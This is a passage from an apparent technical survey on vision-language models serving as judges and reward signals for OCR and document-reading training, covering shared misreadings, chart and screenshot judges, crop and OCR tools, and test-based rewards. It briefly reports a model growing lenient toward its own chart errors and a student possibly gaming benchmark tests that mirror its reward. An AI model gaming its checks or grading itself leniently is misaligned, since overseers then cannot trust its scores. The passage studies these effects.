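The check depends on the assumption that correct readings match and wrong ones differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues state this as their central finding, based on the answers of 210 vision-language models to OCRBench. An image of text usually has one right transcription and many wrong ones, so two models that give the same transcription are probably both right.

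The published numbers support this as a tendency. After the researchers removed GPT-4o's extra wording, 93.0% of the answers that agreed most closely with a reference model were correct, compared with 83.1% under a much looser threshold. But the other 7% of the closest answers were still wrong. Many OCRBench answers are so short that a single different character would have pushed them over the threshold, so in many of these cases the two models probably gave the same answer. Some could be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. The others are errors that both models made, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues don't include in their list of limitations.

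The 7% is a share of the answers on which the student and judge closely agree, but what matters for feedback is c, the share of the student's errors that the judge repeats. Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions, gets 170 wrong and closely agrees with the judge on 600. Then 7% of the 600, or 42 answers, are shared errors, which is about a quarter of all the student's errors. If they closely agree on only 300, the share is about an eighth. All the numbers except the 7% are invented, but they show that c can be large enough to matter even if errors usually diverge.

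The check gives little sign that models from the same developer share more errors, as one might expect given their similar training data. When other Qwen models checked the outputs of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the AUC was 0.918, and when InternVL and GPT-4o did, it was 0.923. If related models often repeated its mistakes, the first number should be clearly lower. However, the test covers only one student and mixes easy outputs with hard ones, so it could miss errors that related models share on blurred digits.

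Rewriting works differently because it gives models a common target, the original word. If olmOCR-2-7B and InternVL3.5-4B both misread the same scrambled word and their errors are independent, the restoration rates that Lee and colleagues measured in FaithC4 imply that both will write the original word about 27% of the time (0.59 × 0.46). A judge like Gemini-3-Flash, which restored no scrambled words, would not share this kind of error.

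The two findings don't contradict each other. How often wrong readings coincide depends on how many plausible wrong readings there are. If two models independently pick from the same wrong readings with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

chance of the same wrong reading = q₁² + q₂² + …

A misspelled common word has one obvious wrong reading, so the sum is close to 1. A small, blurred 8 has several plausible wrong readings. If a model that misreads it is equally likely to write 0, 3, 6 or 9, two models that both misread it will agree 25% of the time. If the smudge looks most like a 6, with probabilities of 70% for 6 and 10% for each of the others, they will agree 52% of the time. An illegible sentence has thousands of plausible completions, so the sum is almost zero.

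The research on misreading largely fits this pattern, including the differing invented text that Gardella and colleagues found in the Uruguayan archive. On real scans of Greek and Arabic books, Karamolegkou and colleagues found models repeating themselves in loops, adding formatting code and switching to another script. Errors like these make transcripts differ widely, so the check catches them easily. Errors in a receipt's total are harder to catch because there are few candidate digits. None of these studies measured how often two models misread a digit in the same way, so the 25% and 52% remain illustrations.

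Even when a model is wrong for another reason, the text on the page can lead other models to the same wrong answer. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B for one highlighted word, most of the completely wrong answers were other prominent words from the same document. On a receipt, a model could return the subtotal when asked for the total. A second model that makes the same kind of mistake has few numbers to choose from, so it could also return the subtotal.

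Models can also fail on the same images without giving the same answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question asked about and measured how much six models' predictions changed. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 40% to 97% of predictions barely changed. The models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same images. Across three sets of general visual questions, the rank correlation between two models' sensitivity averaged 0.40, and it was still 0.37 for models from different families.

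The study doesn't test reading, and most of its questions have very few possible answers. Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must have given the same answer. But an RLAIF-V judge also faces a yes/no question when asked "Is the total 28.86?" It can answer yes even if it would have written 28.85 when transcribing the receipt. Making it write the number first preserves the disagreement that the check relies on.

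### Charts drawn from known data

Researchers can get exact answers for charts without human graders by drawing the charts with a program. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, where they needed a judge to grade charts drawn by a model they were training. They first tested a much newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 840 correct charts with 52,169 questions.

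The judge isn't given the intended answer. It looks at the image and answers an open question about one detail, such as what the title is or how high a bar reaches. Fixed rules then compare its answer with the data, which makes this a transcribe-and-compare check.

| Type of question | Questions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, labels and other text | 10,776 | 99.2% |
| Layout and structure | 12,011 | 99.0% |
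| Which value, color or marker belongs to what | 29,382 | 97.6% |
| Of these, reading a value from a bar, point or other mark | 14,421 | 96.5% |
| All questions | 52,169 | 98.3% |

These results are strong, and they suggest that the scores from 2024 models are out of date. Still, an average chart has 62 questions, so an error rate of 1.7% averages about one wrong answer per chart. The errors may cluster on a few charts, but a reward that required every detail to match could easily penalize a perfect drawing.

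The rule for values is also generous, since it counts a reading as correct if it is within 5 units or 10% of the true value. That makes sense for estimating the height of a bar, but it would accept 28.86 for 28.88. The 99.2% for text is a better guide to reading printed characters because text must match exactly. But that figure applies to clean computer graphics at least 1,280 pixels wide, without the blur, creases or tiny print that make receipts difficult.

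More importantly, the test used correctly spelled charts, so it doesn't show how well the judge reads charts with mistakes. The model being trained often drew incorrect titles, and after three rounds of training the judge marked only 26.9% of its titles as correct. Even that figure is too high if the judge sometimes reads a misspelled title as the expected one.

Wang and colleagues also had the model inspect its own drawings, with results that bear on self-judging. The model improved a great deal at spotting errors planted in program-drawn charts. On questions about the altered detail, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 96.6% after one round of training. On 555 of its own drawings, however, it became more lenient than the outside judge:

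| Share of requirements found to be met | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Model inspecting its own charts | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| Outside judge | 38.9% | 44.2% |

The clearest case is chart type. After one round, the model's approval rate for the chart type in its own charts rose from 45.8% to 90.8%, while the outside judge's rose only from 68.5% to 71.8%. About 12% of the outside judge's answers hit a length limit and counted as failures, so its rates are somewhat too low, but that alone can't easily explain why its approval rose so much less.

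Planted-error tests can miss a model's growing leniency toward its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues' model became more lenient in this way while detecting planted errors in clean charts almost perfectly. They limited the damage by using the model's inspections only to choose which kinds of charts it practiced. A separate program checked every chart they used as a training target.

### Three points for invented labels

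A judge can have the right answer, notice that a response contains invented text and still give it substantial credit. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) give an example in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*. The question was how many labeled epochs a timeline's horizontal axis had and what they were called. The correct answer was four: Ancient Algorithms, Medieval Methods, Renaissance Techniques and Modern Simulations.

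Phi-4 also answered that there were four, but called them Early Adopters, Historical Adopters, General Adoption and Late Adopters, none of which are names on the chart. The judge, Gemini-3-pro, was given both the chart and the correct answer. It labeled the error "Hallucination" and scored the answer 3 out of 5.

A score of 3 fits the instructions reasonably well, since the scale gives 3 points to an answer that is partly correct but contains errors, and Phi-4 got the number right. But a 3 is hard to justify as a reward, because an answer that leaves out the names has no clear advantage over one that invents them, and an empty answer gets 0. If all of a student's answers to the question had the right number but different invented names, they might all score 3, and training would not discourage inventing names.

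Shih and colleagues suggest using the judge's scores, error types and explanations as training signals. Here the error type would be much more useful than the score. A developer could set the reward to zero whenever the judge reports invented text, or score the number and the names separately.

The problem doesn't show up in the judge's average scores. Across 50 image questions, the judge gave Phi-4 an average of 2.24, almost the same as the three human raters' combined average of 2.22. The raters' individual averages ranged from 1.80 to 2.66. Averages can match closely even if the judge scores some answers too high and others too low, and training depends on the individual scores.

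### Judges that read screenshots

Computer-use agents are models that operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Judges often decide from screenshots whether an agent has completed its task, and much of the evidence is text, such as the date on a booking or the price in a shopping cart. The four audits discussed here compare these judges with people or with benchmark labels, but none measures misread text separately.

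In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five older models each task and its final screenshot. The models' verdicts matched the benchmarks' labels in 66% to 91% of cases. GPT-4o reached 91% on a set of Mac tasks but only 71% on a Windows set. The final screen often doesn't show whether a task succeeded, so even a judge that read every screenshot correctly would make mistakes.

Judges can do considerably better with more evidence. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), Qwen3-VL-Plus checked 518 intermediate steps, and its verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 with the consensus of two people (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mainly because a window covered the relevant part of the screen or a result was visible only briefly. The paper doesn't list misread text among the causes, which is mild evidence that it was rare on ordinary, sharp screens.

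False approvals do the most damage in training because they reward failed attempts. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured false approval rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, two established judges. Their own system reduced the rate to between 1% and 8%. It splits the task into separate requirements, finds the most relevant screenshots for each and extracts the evidence before scoring. It also scores the task with and without the screenshots to expose the agent's claims that the images don't support.

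The comparison doesn't separate the effect of these steps from that of the model, since the new system runs on GPT-5.2 while WebVoyager uses GPT-4o and WebJudge uses o4-mini. Extracting evidence before giving a verdict resembles the transcribe-and-compare check, and it seems to help for similar reasons. But Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6. A judge that applies this principle might detect that a price was misread by two cents and still accept it.

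Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reexamines recorded failures to separate real agent errors from faulty grading, broken tasks and cases without enough evidence. A judge that disagrees with a benchmark, as in CUAAudit, may therefore sometimes be right. But the 2026 reexamination relies on two vision-language models to review the screenshots, so text that both models misread could also distort its corrections.

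## Experiments with higher resolution, crops and OCR tools

A judge that misses a misread price may need a closer view of the digits, a second reading from an OCR engine or a better procedure for checking. In two studies that gave judges extra tools, the tools helped only when the researchers had also guided or trained the judge to use them. The gains were modest, and neither study's tools included an OCR engine.

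Most of the evidence on resolution, crops and OCR text comes from models that answer questions about an image rather than judge another model's answers. It shows what a judge could read with better input, but not whether the judge would then lower the score of an answer that misreads the text.

### Object detectors and a guided procedure

Zhao and colleagues built VIA-Judge-Agent to help judges name the failures in answers written for blind and partially sighted people, the task on which GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.6% of the time. The system needs no training and works in four stages:

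1. The judge reads the answer without the video and looks for faults of form, such as redundancy.
2. Separate programs detect and outline objects, estimate depth, locate things in three dimensions and track them between frames.
3. The judge uses this evidence to check what the answer claims to see, then its reasoning, then the action it recommends. Each verdict comes with a confidence score.
4. The system returns the two failures with the highest confidence.

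None of these programs reads text. A detector can locate the bus in a street scene, but the judge still has to read the number on its front from the same pixels as before.

VIA-Judge-Agent raised the share of failures named correctly by an average of 4.6 points across two judges and three datasets, with gains ranging from 2.4 to 6.4 points. To find the source of these gains, Zhao and colleagues removed the tools and the guided procedure in turn, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The last row of the table comes from a larger sample, on which the full system scored 29.5%.

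| Version | Names the planted failure |
|---|---|
| Tools and guided procedure | 29.8% |
| Guided procedure only | 25.9% |
| Tools only | 21.1% |
| Neither | 24.8% |

The tools added about 4 points when the judge also had the procedure. With the tools but not the procedure, the judge did worse than with neither, perhaps because a list of objects and distances distracts a judge that hasn't been told what to check. The researchers removed all the tools at once, so the test doesn't show what each one contributed.

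The tools are also slow. A plain judge took about 13.5 seconds per answer, and VIA-Judge-Agent took 64 to 124 seconds. Grading eight answers to each of 4,000 prompts, one at a time, would take 5 days with the plain judge and 24 to 46 days with the agent.

Zhao and colleagues then had models revise their answers using the feedback. Two of the researchers compared 100 revised answers per dataset with the originals. Revisions based on the agent's feedback beat the original 15.0 percentage points more often than revisions based on the plain judge's feedback, but the difference was 27 points on one dataset and 3 on another. In a pilot study, two blind or partially sighted people made 40 comparisons, preferring the agent's version in 27 and the plain judge's in 7. They rated how clear, helpful and safe the answers seemed without checking them against the video, so they could have preferred a well-phrased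 answer that gave the wrong bus number.

### A judge that crops images and fetches pages

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge that decides when to use tools. It can zoom in on part of an image, fetch pages from a long document, and run 19 checks on the text of an answer, such as counting its words. The judge reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating this until it reaches a verdict.

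In one example, the judge must choose between two answers that give different zip codes for mailing a consumer complaint form, 89104 and 89706. The original Qwen model chose 89104, citing an address in Las Vegas. ARM-Thinker searched the document, found the mailing address in Carson City on page 5 and correctly chose 89706. The tool helped by finding the right page, and nothing in the example suggests that the digits there were hard to read.

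The judge learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning (GRPO). Early rewards encouraged any reasonable attempt to use a tool. Later rewards depended on a correct verdict, with a bonus if the judge had also used a tool successfully. Ding and colleagues could check the verdicts because the reinforcement learning cases used planted errors, pairing a known correct answer with a flawed one written by GPT-4o-mini. About 40,000 of the roughly 46,000 worked examples came instead from existing preference data used to train the judge LLaVA-Critic.

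The bonus for tool calls made a small difference. When the researchers rewarded only accuracy and format, the judge made about 0.7 tool calls per case and reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding a fixed bonus for every call raised these to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. The reward that depended on the verdict did best, and it led to slightly fewer calls than the fixed bonus did.

Ding and colleagues tested the judges on ARMBench-VL, their own benchmark of 1,499 items covering image details, long documents and instructions with several constraints.

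| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 46.1% | 44.3% |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2% | 64.6% |

ARM-Thinker with tools scores 18.5 points higher than the original model without them. Without tools, ARM-Thinker still scores 13.1 points higher, so most of the improvement came from learning to judge. Better views of the image can't account for all of the other 5.4 points, because a third of the items test constraints such as word counts, where the useful tools check text.

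On long documents, ARM-Thinker scored 52.4%, up from 41.1% for the original model but below GPT-4o's 58.7%. These results are weak, since most of the document items ask the judge to choose between two answers, and guessing would get about half of those right. ARM-Thinker scored 67.6% on details in images, but that score combines text with other details, such as which animals are printed on a box.

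### How a crop adds pixels

A crop helps a judge read small print only if the software cuts it from the original image. In *VISOR* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents, the model marks a box on the version of the page it receives. A program then converts the coordinates to the original high-resolution page, expands the box by 28 pixels on each side so that nothing at the edge is lost, cuts out the region and resizes it to a standard size.

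The A4 scan reaches GPT-4o at 768 × 1,085 pixels, with characters 9 to 11 pixels high. If the model marks a box of 200 × 60 pixels around the total, the same box measures about 646 × 194 pixels on the original scan, or 702 × 250 with the margin. GPT-4o can receive a crop of that size without shrinking it, so the characters are again 30 to 35 pixels high, and the gap that distinguishes a 6 from an 8 is again about eight pixels. Enlarging the box from the shrunken copy instead would make the digits bigger but leave the gap just as gray.

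### Readers with fewer pixels

*Look Where It Matters* (Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when the image shrinks and how much it regains from crops. The paper's system, AwaRes, first shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image at half its normal width and height. The model can answer at once or request high-resolution crops from a fixed list of ten: four quadrants, four halves, the center and the whole image.

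The table compares the system with three others built on the same model, all trained to zoom in while reasoning. The scores cover questions about charts (ChartQA) and documents (DocVQA), and the text-reading tasks of OCRBench.

| Reader | ChartQA | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution image | 79.8 | 94.0 | 81.1 |
| Half width and height | 65.0 | 91.0 | 70.7 |
| AwaRes | 80.6 | 94.4 | 81.3 |
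| PixelReasoner | 87.9 | 92.9 | 70.8 |
| DeepEyes | 61.8 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| ERGO | 80.3 | 59.8 | 74.6 |

Halving the width and height lowered scores by 14.8 points on charts but only 3.0 on documents. Charts often use small labels, and the surrounding words give little help with reading a number. AwaRes recovered the whole loss with the crops it requested, and across six benchmarks it used an average of 36% of the image tokens that the full-resolution model needed. Its scores did not rise much above the full-resolution scores, which makes sense because the crops contain no detail that the full image lacks. This kind of crop could therefore help a judge a lot if it receives a shrunken page, but would add little if it already receives every pixel of the scan.

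The other three systems show that zooming doesn't reliably help. PixelReasoner gained 8 points on charts but lost 10 on OCRBench, and ERGO scored 34 points below the plain model on documents. A drop that large may be due as much to the format of the answers as to poor reading, since these systems were trained to produce long chains of reasoning.

When Sun and colleagues shrank images of printed science questions, most models' accuracy held until the images fell below half their original width and height, then dropped sharply. InternVL3.5-8B was not affected, which the researchers attribute to a component that adapts how the model handles resolution. A compact rendering in 10-point type even did better than images with more pixels. Extra pixels evidently help until the characters are legible and add little after that. Receipts may need higher resolution, because a reader can answer a science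 question with a few letters missing but can't give a total with one digit missing.

### Deciding when to zoom

A crop tool helps only if the model detects that it needs a closer look. A model that confidently reads a blurred price as 28.86 won't request a crop, so the tool goes unused on exactly the images that cause shared misreadings.

Shabtay and colleagues trained AwaRes to make this decision from examples. They had a model answer each question from the small image and from the full one, and a language model compared both answers with the correct one. If the small image was enough, the example taught AwaRes to answer directly. Otherwise, a much larger model marked the region containing the evidence. By these labels, AwaRes should have answered directly in 80.8% of cases, but after learning from the examples it requested crops too often and answered directly in only 46.3%. Reinforcement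 learning, with a small penalty for each crop and a larger one for failing to request a needed crop, raised this share to 72.2%.

When trained with reinforcement learning alone, the model hardly used the crop tool, relied on the small image and lost accuracy. When Shabtay and colleagues only prompted a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to use the tool, it scored 69.7 on ChartQA and 77.8 on OCRBench, below the trained 7-billion-parameter model on both.

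Ding and colleagues saw a stronger effect when they tested their models as readers on V\*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs. Access to tools lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 75.4% to 50.3% but raised ARM-Thinker's from 82.2% to 86.4%.

For receipts and forms, a developer may not need the model to decide what to crop. A program can cut out the total, the date and every other number from the original scan and send each crop to the judge. This uses more image tokens, but it works whether or not the judge flags its own reading as uncertain.

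### Errors that a sharper image can't fix

Sharper images help most with characters that are small or blurred. In the idealized calculation at the beginning, the surrounding words outweighed a blurred character but not a crisp one, so a crop could correct that misreading. But suppose the printed word is "Jonh", and a crisp scan favors that spelling by 1,000 to 1 while the model's expectations favor "John" by 5,000 to 1. The model would still favor "John" by 5 to 1.

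The FaithC4 experiment supports this, since some models rewrote scrambled words even on its clean pages. Enlarging those words might help a little by strengthening the visual evidence, but an instruction to copy exactly helped two models considerably without any change to the image.

A crop can't recover text that the original image doesn't contain, such as a tax amount under a coffee stain. Cutting away the surrounding stain can make the remaining marks look like faint digits, which may lead a judge to accept an invented amount. Cropping also doesn't help if the judge selects the wrong number, such as the subtotal when the question is about the total.

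Some failures that look like poor reading have another cause. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could alter accuracy by up to 38 points, and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. But the two models they asked to transcribe the handwriting could mostly read it, with word error rates of 0.9% to 6.1%. The models were also not significantly more likely to answer a question wrong when its transcript was worse.

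The earlier formula shows how much a better image could improve feedback. In the example of 60 misread prices, half of them on blurred receipts, about 26 went unpenalized. If crops halved the share of blurred misreadings that the judge repeats, the number unpenalized would fall to 19. If crops eliminated shared misreadings, 12 would still go unpenalized, because the judge would read those prices correctly but not mark the answer down.

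If only the judge gets the crop, it rewards 28.88 correctly, but the digit is still a smudge in the student's image, so the student can only learn to guess better. Tang and Shin noticed a similar problem with labels that included text no longer visible in a blurred frame. It is safer to give the student the same crop, or to reward it for saying that it can't read the digit.

### More reasoning about the same image

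Giving a model more time to think is easier than giving it a better image, but seems to help much less when the difficulty is visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, including one about the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer closely related versions of a question correctly every time.

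Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbolic tasks. The 73% depends partly on which questions the researchers included, and tasks such as counting coffee mugs differ from reading a price. The models were also answering questions rather than grading answers. Still, the finding about reasoning agrees with the planted-error tests in FOCUS, where more reasoning effort did not reliably make judges better at catching errors.

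Sun and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They gave models school math problems as images and found that some stopped reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when given a problem as text but only 32 when given the same problem as an image, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. Sun and colleagues then trained it on its own written solutions, paired with the images, without changing the vision encoder. Its accuracy on images rose to 92.7%.

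The two findings are consistent if reasoning helps with the steps after reading. Qwen3-VL-8B had read the problem well enough to solve it and needed to do the arithmetic. A judge that has misread 28.88 as 28.86 can also do the arithmetic, but from the wrong price. Extra reasoning would help the judge only if the sum exposed the mistake or led it to look at the receipt again.

### Replacing the image with a transcript

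A developer can also give the model the text of an image, either with the image or instead of it. Sun and colleagues tested the second option with each model's own transcripts. In one version, the model transcribed and solved the problem in a single response. In the other, it wrote only the transcript, then received it as a new question without the image. The table gives accuracy on the math problems.

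| Reader | Original text | Image | Transcribe and solve together | Solve from own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% |

The transcript helped the first two models greatly, although it contained only what they had read from the image themselves. With the problem presented as ordinary text, they went back to solving it step by step. GPT-5.2 didn't have this difficulty with images, and its own transcript lowered its accuracy by 28 points. It also lost 8.5 points on a small set of questions about Wikipedia screenshots. A transcript can introduce errors and discards the layout, so it is not worth using with a model that already handles the image well.

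A judge might benefit in the same way as the weaker readers. If it had a transcript of the page, it might compare the answer with the page more carefully, which would reduce m, the share of unshared misreadings that it lets pass. But its own transcript would not reduce c, because a judge that reads 28.86 from the receipt will also write 28.86 in its transcript.

A transcript reduces shared misreadings only if it comes from a system that makes different errors. An OCR engine is a natural candidate because it rarely changes unusual text to the expected spelling, but its transcripts may be much worse overall. In VISTA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of reasoning over text shown in images, replacing the image with Tesseract's output cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 52.3% to 33.2%. Some of that loss may come from missing layout rather than wrong characters. The quality of the transcribing system matters,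 since Lee and colleagues got good results on product codes by passing transcripts to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Giving the judge the OCR text along with the image preserves the layout, but the judge's own reading of the image may then disagree with the OCR text.

### When the OCR engine and the judge disagree

Suppose someone photographs a creased receipt with a printed total of 28.88. The crease hides the left side of the last 8, and Tesseract reads 28.83. The judge and the student both read 28.88. A system that always takes Tesseract's reading as correct will penalize the student's correct answer. The table shows how other rules would handle this case.

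| Rule | Effect on the student's correct answer | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the engine | Penalizes it | Poor photographs and small print |
| Trust the judge | Rewards it | Legible text that the judge rewrites |
| Crop the total from the original and have a third model read it | Probably rewards it | Digits that are illegible in the original |
| Accept the reading that matches the sum of the items | Rewards it if the items add up to 28.88 | Names, dates and product codes |
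| Give no reward either way | Leaves it unrewarded | Difficult images, which drop out of training |

Whether to trust the OCR engine or the judge depends on the image. Suppose that on creased receipts the engine misreads 20% of totals and the judge 5%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on up to 24% of the receipts. At that rate, the judge will be right in about 79% of the disagreements, the engine in 17% and neither in 4%.

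On clean pages with unusual spellings, by contrast, the OCR engine can be more reliable than the judge. In FaithC4, Tesseract misread 0.69% of the scrambled English words and Qwen3-VL-4B misread 3.95%. If their errors were independent, Tesseract would be right in about 85% of their disagreements. A system would therefore do better to use the engine's reading for large, sharp type, especially for names and codes that resemble ordinary words, and the judge's reading for blurred or creased photographs. Its designers would first need to measure both error rates on similar images, because some judges match the engine even on clean pages. Gemini-3-Flash misread slightly fewer of the scrambled words than Tesseract did.

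*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* describes Argos, a system that selects scoring functions for each training example from a pool of rule-based and model-based options. Its tasks are broader than reading text, but the same approach could send printed codes to an OCR engine and crumpled receipts to a vision-language model.

The order in which the judge receives the readings may also matter. If the prompt includes "OCR result: 28.83" from the start, the judge may accept the engine's number without checking, much as GPT-5 usually accepted misstated values in VeriOCRBench. Having the judge write down its own reading first avoids this. A program can then apply the developer's chosen rule.

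Discarding examples on which the two systems disagree gives the cleanest rewards. In the creased-receipt example, Tesseract and the judge would both be right on 76% of the totals and would share a wrong reading on at most 1%. At most 1.3% of the remaining totals would therefore be wrong, compared with 5% for the judge alone. But the student would lose nearly a quarter of its examples, mostly the hardest to read. The 1.3% figure also assumes that the two systems' errors are independent, and a crease that makes Tesseract misread an 8 as a 3 could cause the same error in the judge.

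## Training experiments with rewards that check the text

If a developer has the correct text of a page, a program can compare it with the student's transcript, so no judge has to read the image during training. Rewards based on this comparison usually improve transcripts. The gains are clearest for tables, formulas and ordinary blocks of text, and least reliable on old scans, which are among the hardest pages to read. Correct text is scarce, so most developers either generate pages themselves or have another model transcribe existing ones.

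### How olmOCR 2 makes pages with known text

Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, describe how they trained olmOCR 2. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and first trained it on about 268,000 transcribed pages. Then they used reinforcement learning on a much smaller set of re-created pages:

1. They took a page from a real document that is hard to transcribe, such as a paper full of equations.
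2. Claude Sonnet 4 described the layout of the page and wrote HTML code to reproduce it.
3. A program turned the code into an image. Claude compared this image with the original and revised the code.
4. A program generated tests from the final code. A test might check that a phrase appears, that a page number has been left out, that one sentence comes before another, or that a table cell has the right neighbors.
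5. The student transcribed the re-created page 28 times. Each transcript's reward was the share of tests it passed, so passing four out of six earned 0.67. Two further rewards covered the format of the output.

The reward stays correct even if Claude misreads the original page. If it reads 28.88 as 28.86, the re-created page shows 28.86, which is then the correct answer. No model reads the image to grade the student's answer, so c, the chance of a shared misreading, is zero. Errors go unpenalized only when no test covers them. The method is also cheap, at about $0.12 per page, and the 2,186 pages produced 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page.

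*LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) applied much the same method to LightOnOCR-2, a model with 1 billion parameters, and added penalties for repetition loops and badly formed formulas. The table shows the percentage of olmOCR-Bench tests that each model passed before and after reinforcement learning.

| Type of page | olmOCR 2 | LightOnOCR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with formulas | 70.8 → 83.0 | 84.9 → 89.6 |
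| Old scans with formulas | 79.3 → 82.3 | 80.3 → 85.6 |
| Tables | 77.9 → 84.9 | 86.7 → 89.0 |
| Long passages in tiny type | 78.7 → 81.9 | 89.1 → 91.4 |
| Several columns | 81.3 → 83.7 | 84.6 → 84.8 |
| Other old scans | 45.6 → 47.7 | 47.0 → 42.2 |
| Overall | 78.3 → 82.4 | 81.8 → 83.2 |

The overall scores include categories not listed here, and LightOnOCR-2's leaves out the tests on headers and footers.

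Some of olmOCR 2's 4.1-point gain may come from another step, in which Poznanski and colleagues averaged the weights of six trained copies of the model. Part of the jump on papers with formulas also just restores earlier performance, since a version trained on their older set of transcripts had scored 78.6 on those pages before any reinforcement learning. LightOnOCR-2's smaller gain comes from a cleaner comparison.

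The benchmark uses the same kinds of tests as the reward, so a student could score higher by learning what the tests check. Results were less favorable on OmniDocBench, which relies heavily on edit distance. LightOnOCR-2 improved on tables, but its error on English text rose from 0.059 to 0.082. When Taghadouini and colleagues trained their previous model the same way, its error on English text nearly tripled, from 0.090 to 0.267. They point out that edit distance is sensitive to formatting. Their reward also encouraged the model to transcribe headers and page numbers, which would raise the error wherever the benchmark's reference text omits them.

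Formatting is a less convincing explanation for the drop on old scans, where scores on pass/fail tests also fell. The re-created pages are probably too clean, so a student trained on their crisp computer-generated text gets little practice with faded type.

This training doesn't prevent rewriting either, since olmOCR 2 still restored about 3 in 100 scrambled English words in FaithC4. On a page without misprints, the expected word is also the printed one, so a student model that relies on context passes the same tests as one that reads every letter. To penalize rewriting, a developer would have to put misprints in the training pages.

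### A wrong digit under two kinds of reward

Infinity-Parser, another OCR-specialized model, also learned from synthetic HTML pages, but its reward combined edit distance over the whole page with checks on the number of paragraphs and the reading order. Poznanski and colleagues argue that edit distance often penalizes the wrong things. For example, a figure caption can correctly come before or after a paragraph, but edit distance counts a large error if its position differs from the reference text.

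An invented example shows how this can hide a misread number. A page has 2,000 characters, including an 80-character caption and a table with the price 28.88, which is 28.86 in some transcripts. Moving the caption adds about 160 to the edit distance, because it means deleting 80 characters in one place and inserting them in another, while the wrong digit adds 1. The page has 14 tests, and the accompanying table shows the rewards with and without a test on the price.

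| Price | Caption | Edit-distance reward | Tests, price covered | Tests, price not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | As in reference | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | As in reference | 0.9995 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Right | Moved | 0.9200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Moved | 0.9195 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Suppose a group of eight transcripts has two of each kind. With edit distance as the reward, their GRPO advantages from top to bottom are +1.006, +0.994, −0.994 and −1.006. The wrong price lowers a transcript's advantage by about 0.01 and the moved caption lowers it by about 2, so the student learns where to put captions and almost nothing about the price. With a test on the price as the reward, the advantages are +1 for the right price and −1 for the wrong one, wherever the caption is.

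When the reward is based on edit distance, the wrong digit has little effect because other differences between the transcripts are so much larger. If the eight transcripts differed only in the price, GRPO would divide by a very small spread, and the digit would matter a great deal even though it changes the reward only slightly.

The last column shows the weakness of pass/fail tests. olmOCR 2's tests cover randomly chosen table cells. If five tests each check a different cell in a 60-cell table, the price has about a 1 in 12 chance of being checked. The same tests apply to every transcript of a page, so if none of them covers the price, no transcript is penalized for misreading it.

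The two approaches produced similar results on olmOCR-Bench, where Infinity-Parser scored 82.5 and olmOCR 2 scored 82.4, although only olmOCR 2 trained on the kind of test the benchmark uses. The models also differ in their training data, so the scores don't show that the rewards are equally good, but they give little reason to think that pass/fail tests are much better overall.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, kept edit distance and tried to make it more sensitive. They scored text blocks, formulas and tables separately, each with a suitable measure. They also raised the reward to a power that grows from 1 toward 9 during training, which widens the gaps between the rewards for nearly perfect transcripts. The table gives their results for text, where lower is better, and for tables, where higher is better. In each cell, the first number is for OmniDocBench and the second is for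 a harder set.

| Training | Text error | Table score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.036 / 0.091 | 89.3 / 83.2 |
| Plain edit distance | 0.024 / 0.033 | 90.1 / 86.0 |
| Tree edit distance | – | 91.7 / 87.2 |
| Best distance with growing power | 0.013 / 0.022 | 93.0 / 90.6 |

Tree edit distance compares tables as rows and cells instead of as one string of characters. For text, training on plain edit distance alone cut the error by a third on OmniDocBench and by nearly two thirds on the harder set. This is good evidence that checking the text directly can reduce transcription errors, although the student was evaluated on the same measure it was trained on.

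Scoring elements separately may matter as much as raising rewards to a growing power. In the caption example, raising page-wide rewards to the ninth power would increase the penalty for the wrong price only from about 0.013 to 0.017. Scoring the table by itself would remove the caption from the comparison.

### Earning a reward without reading

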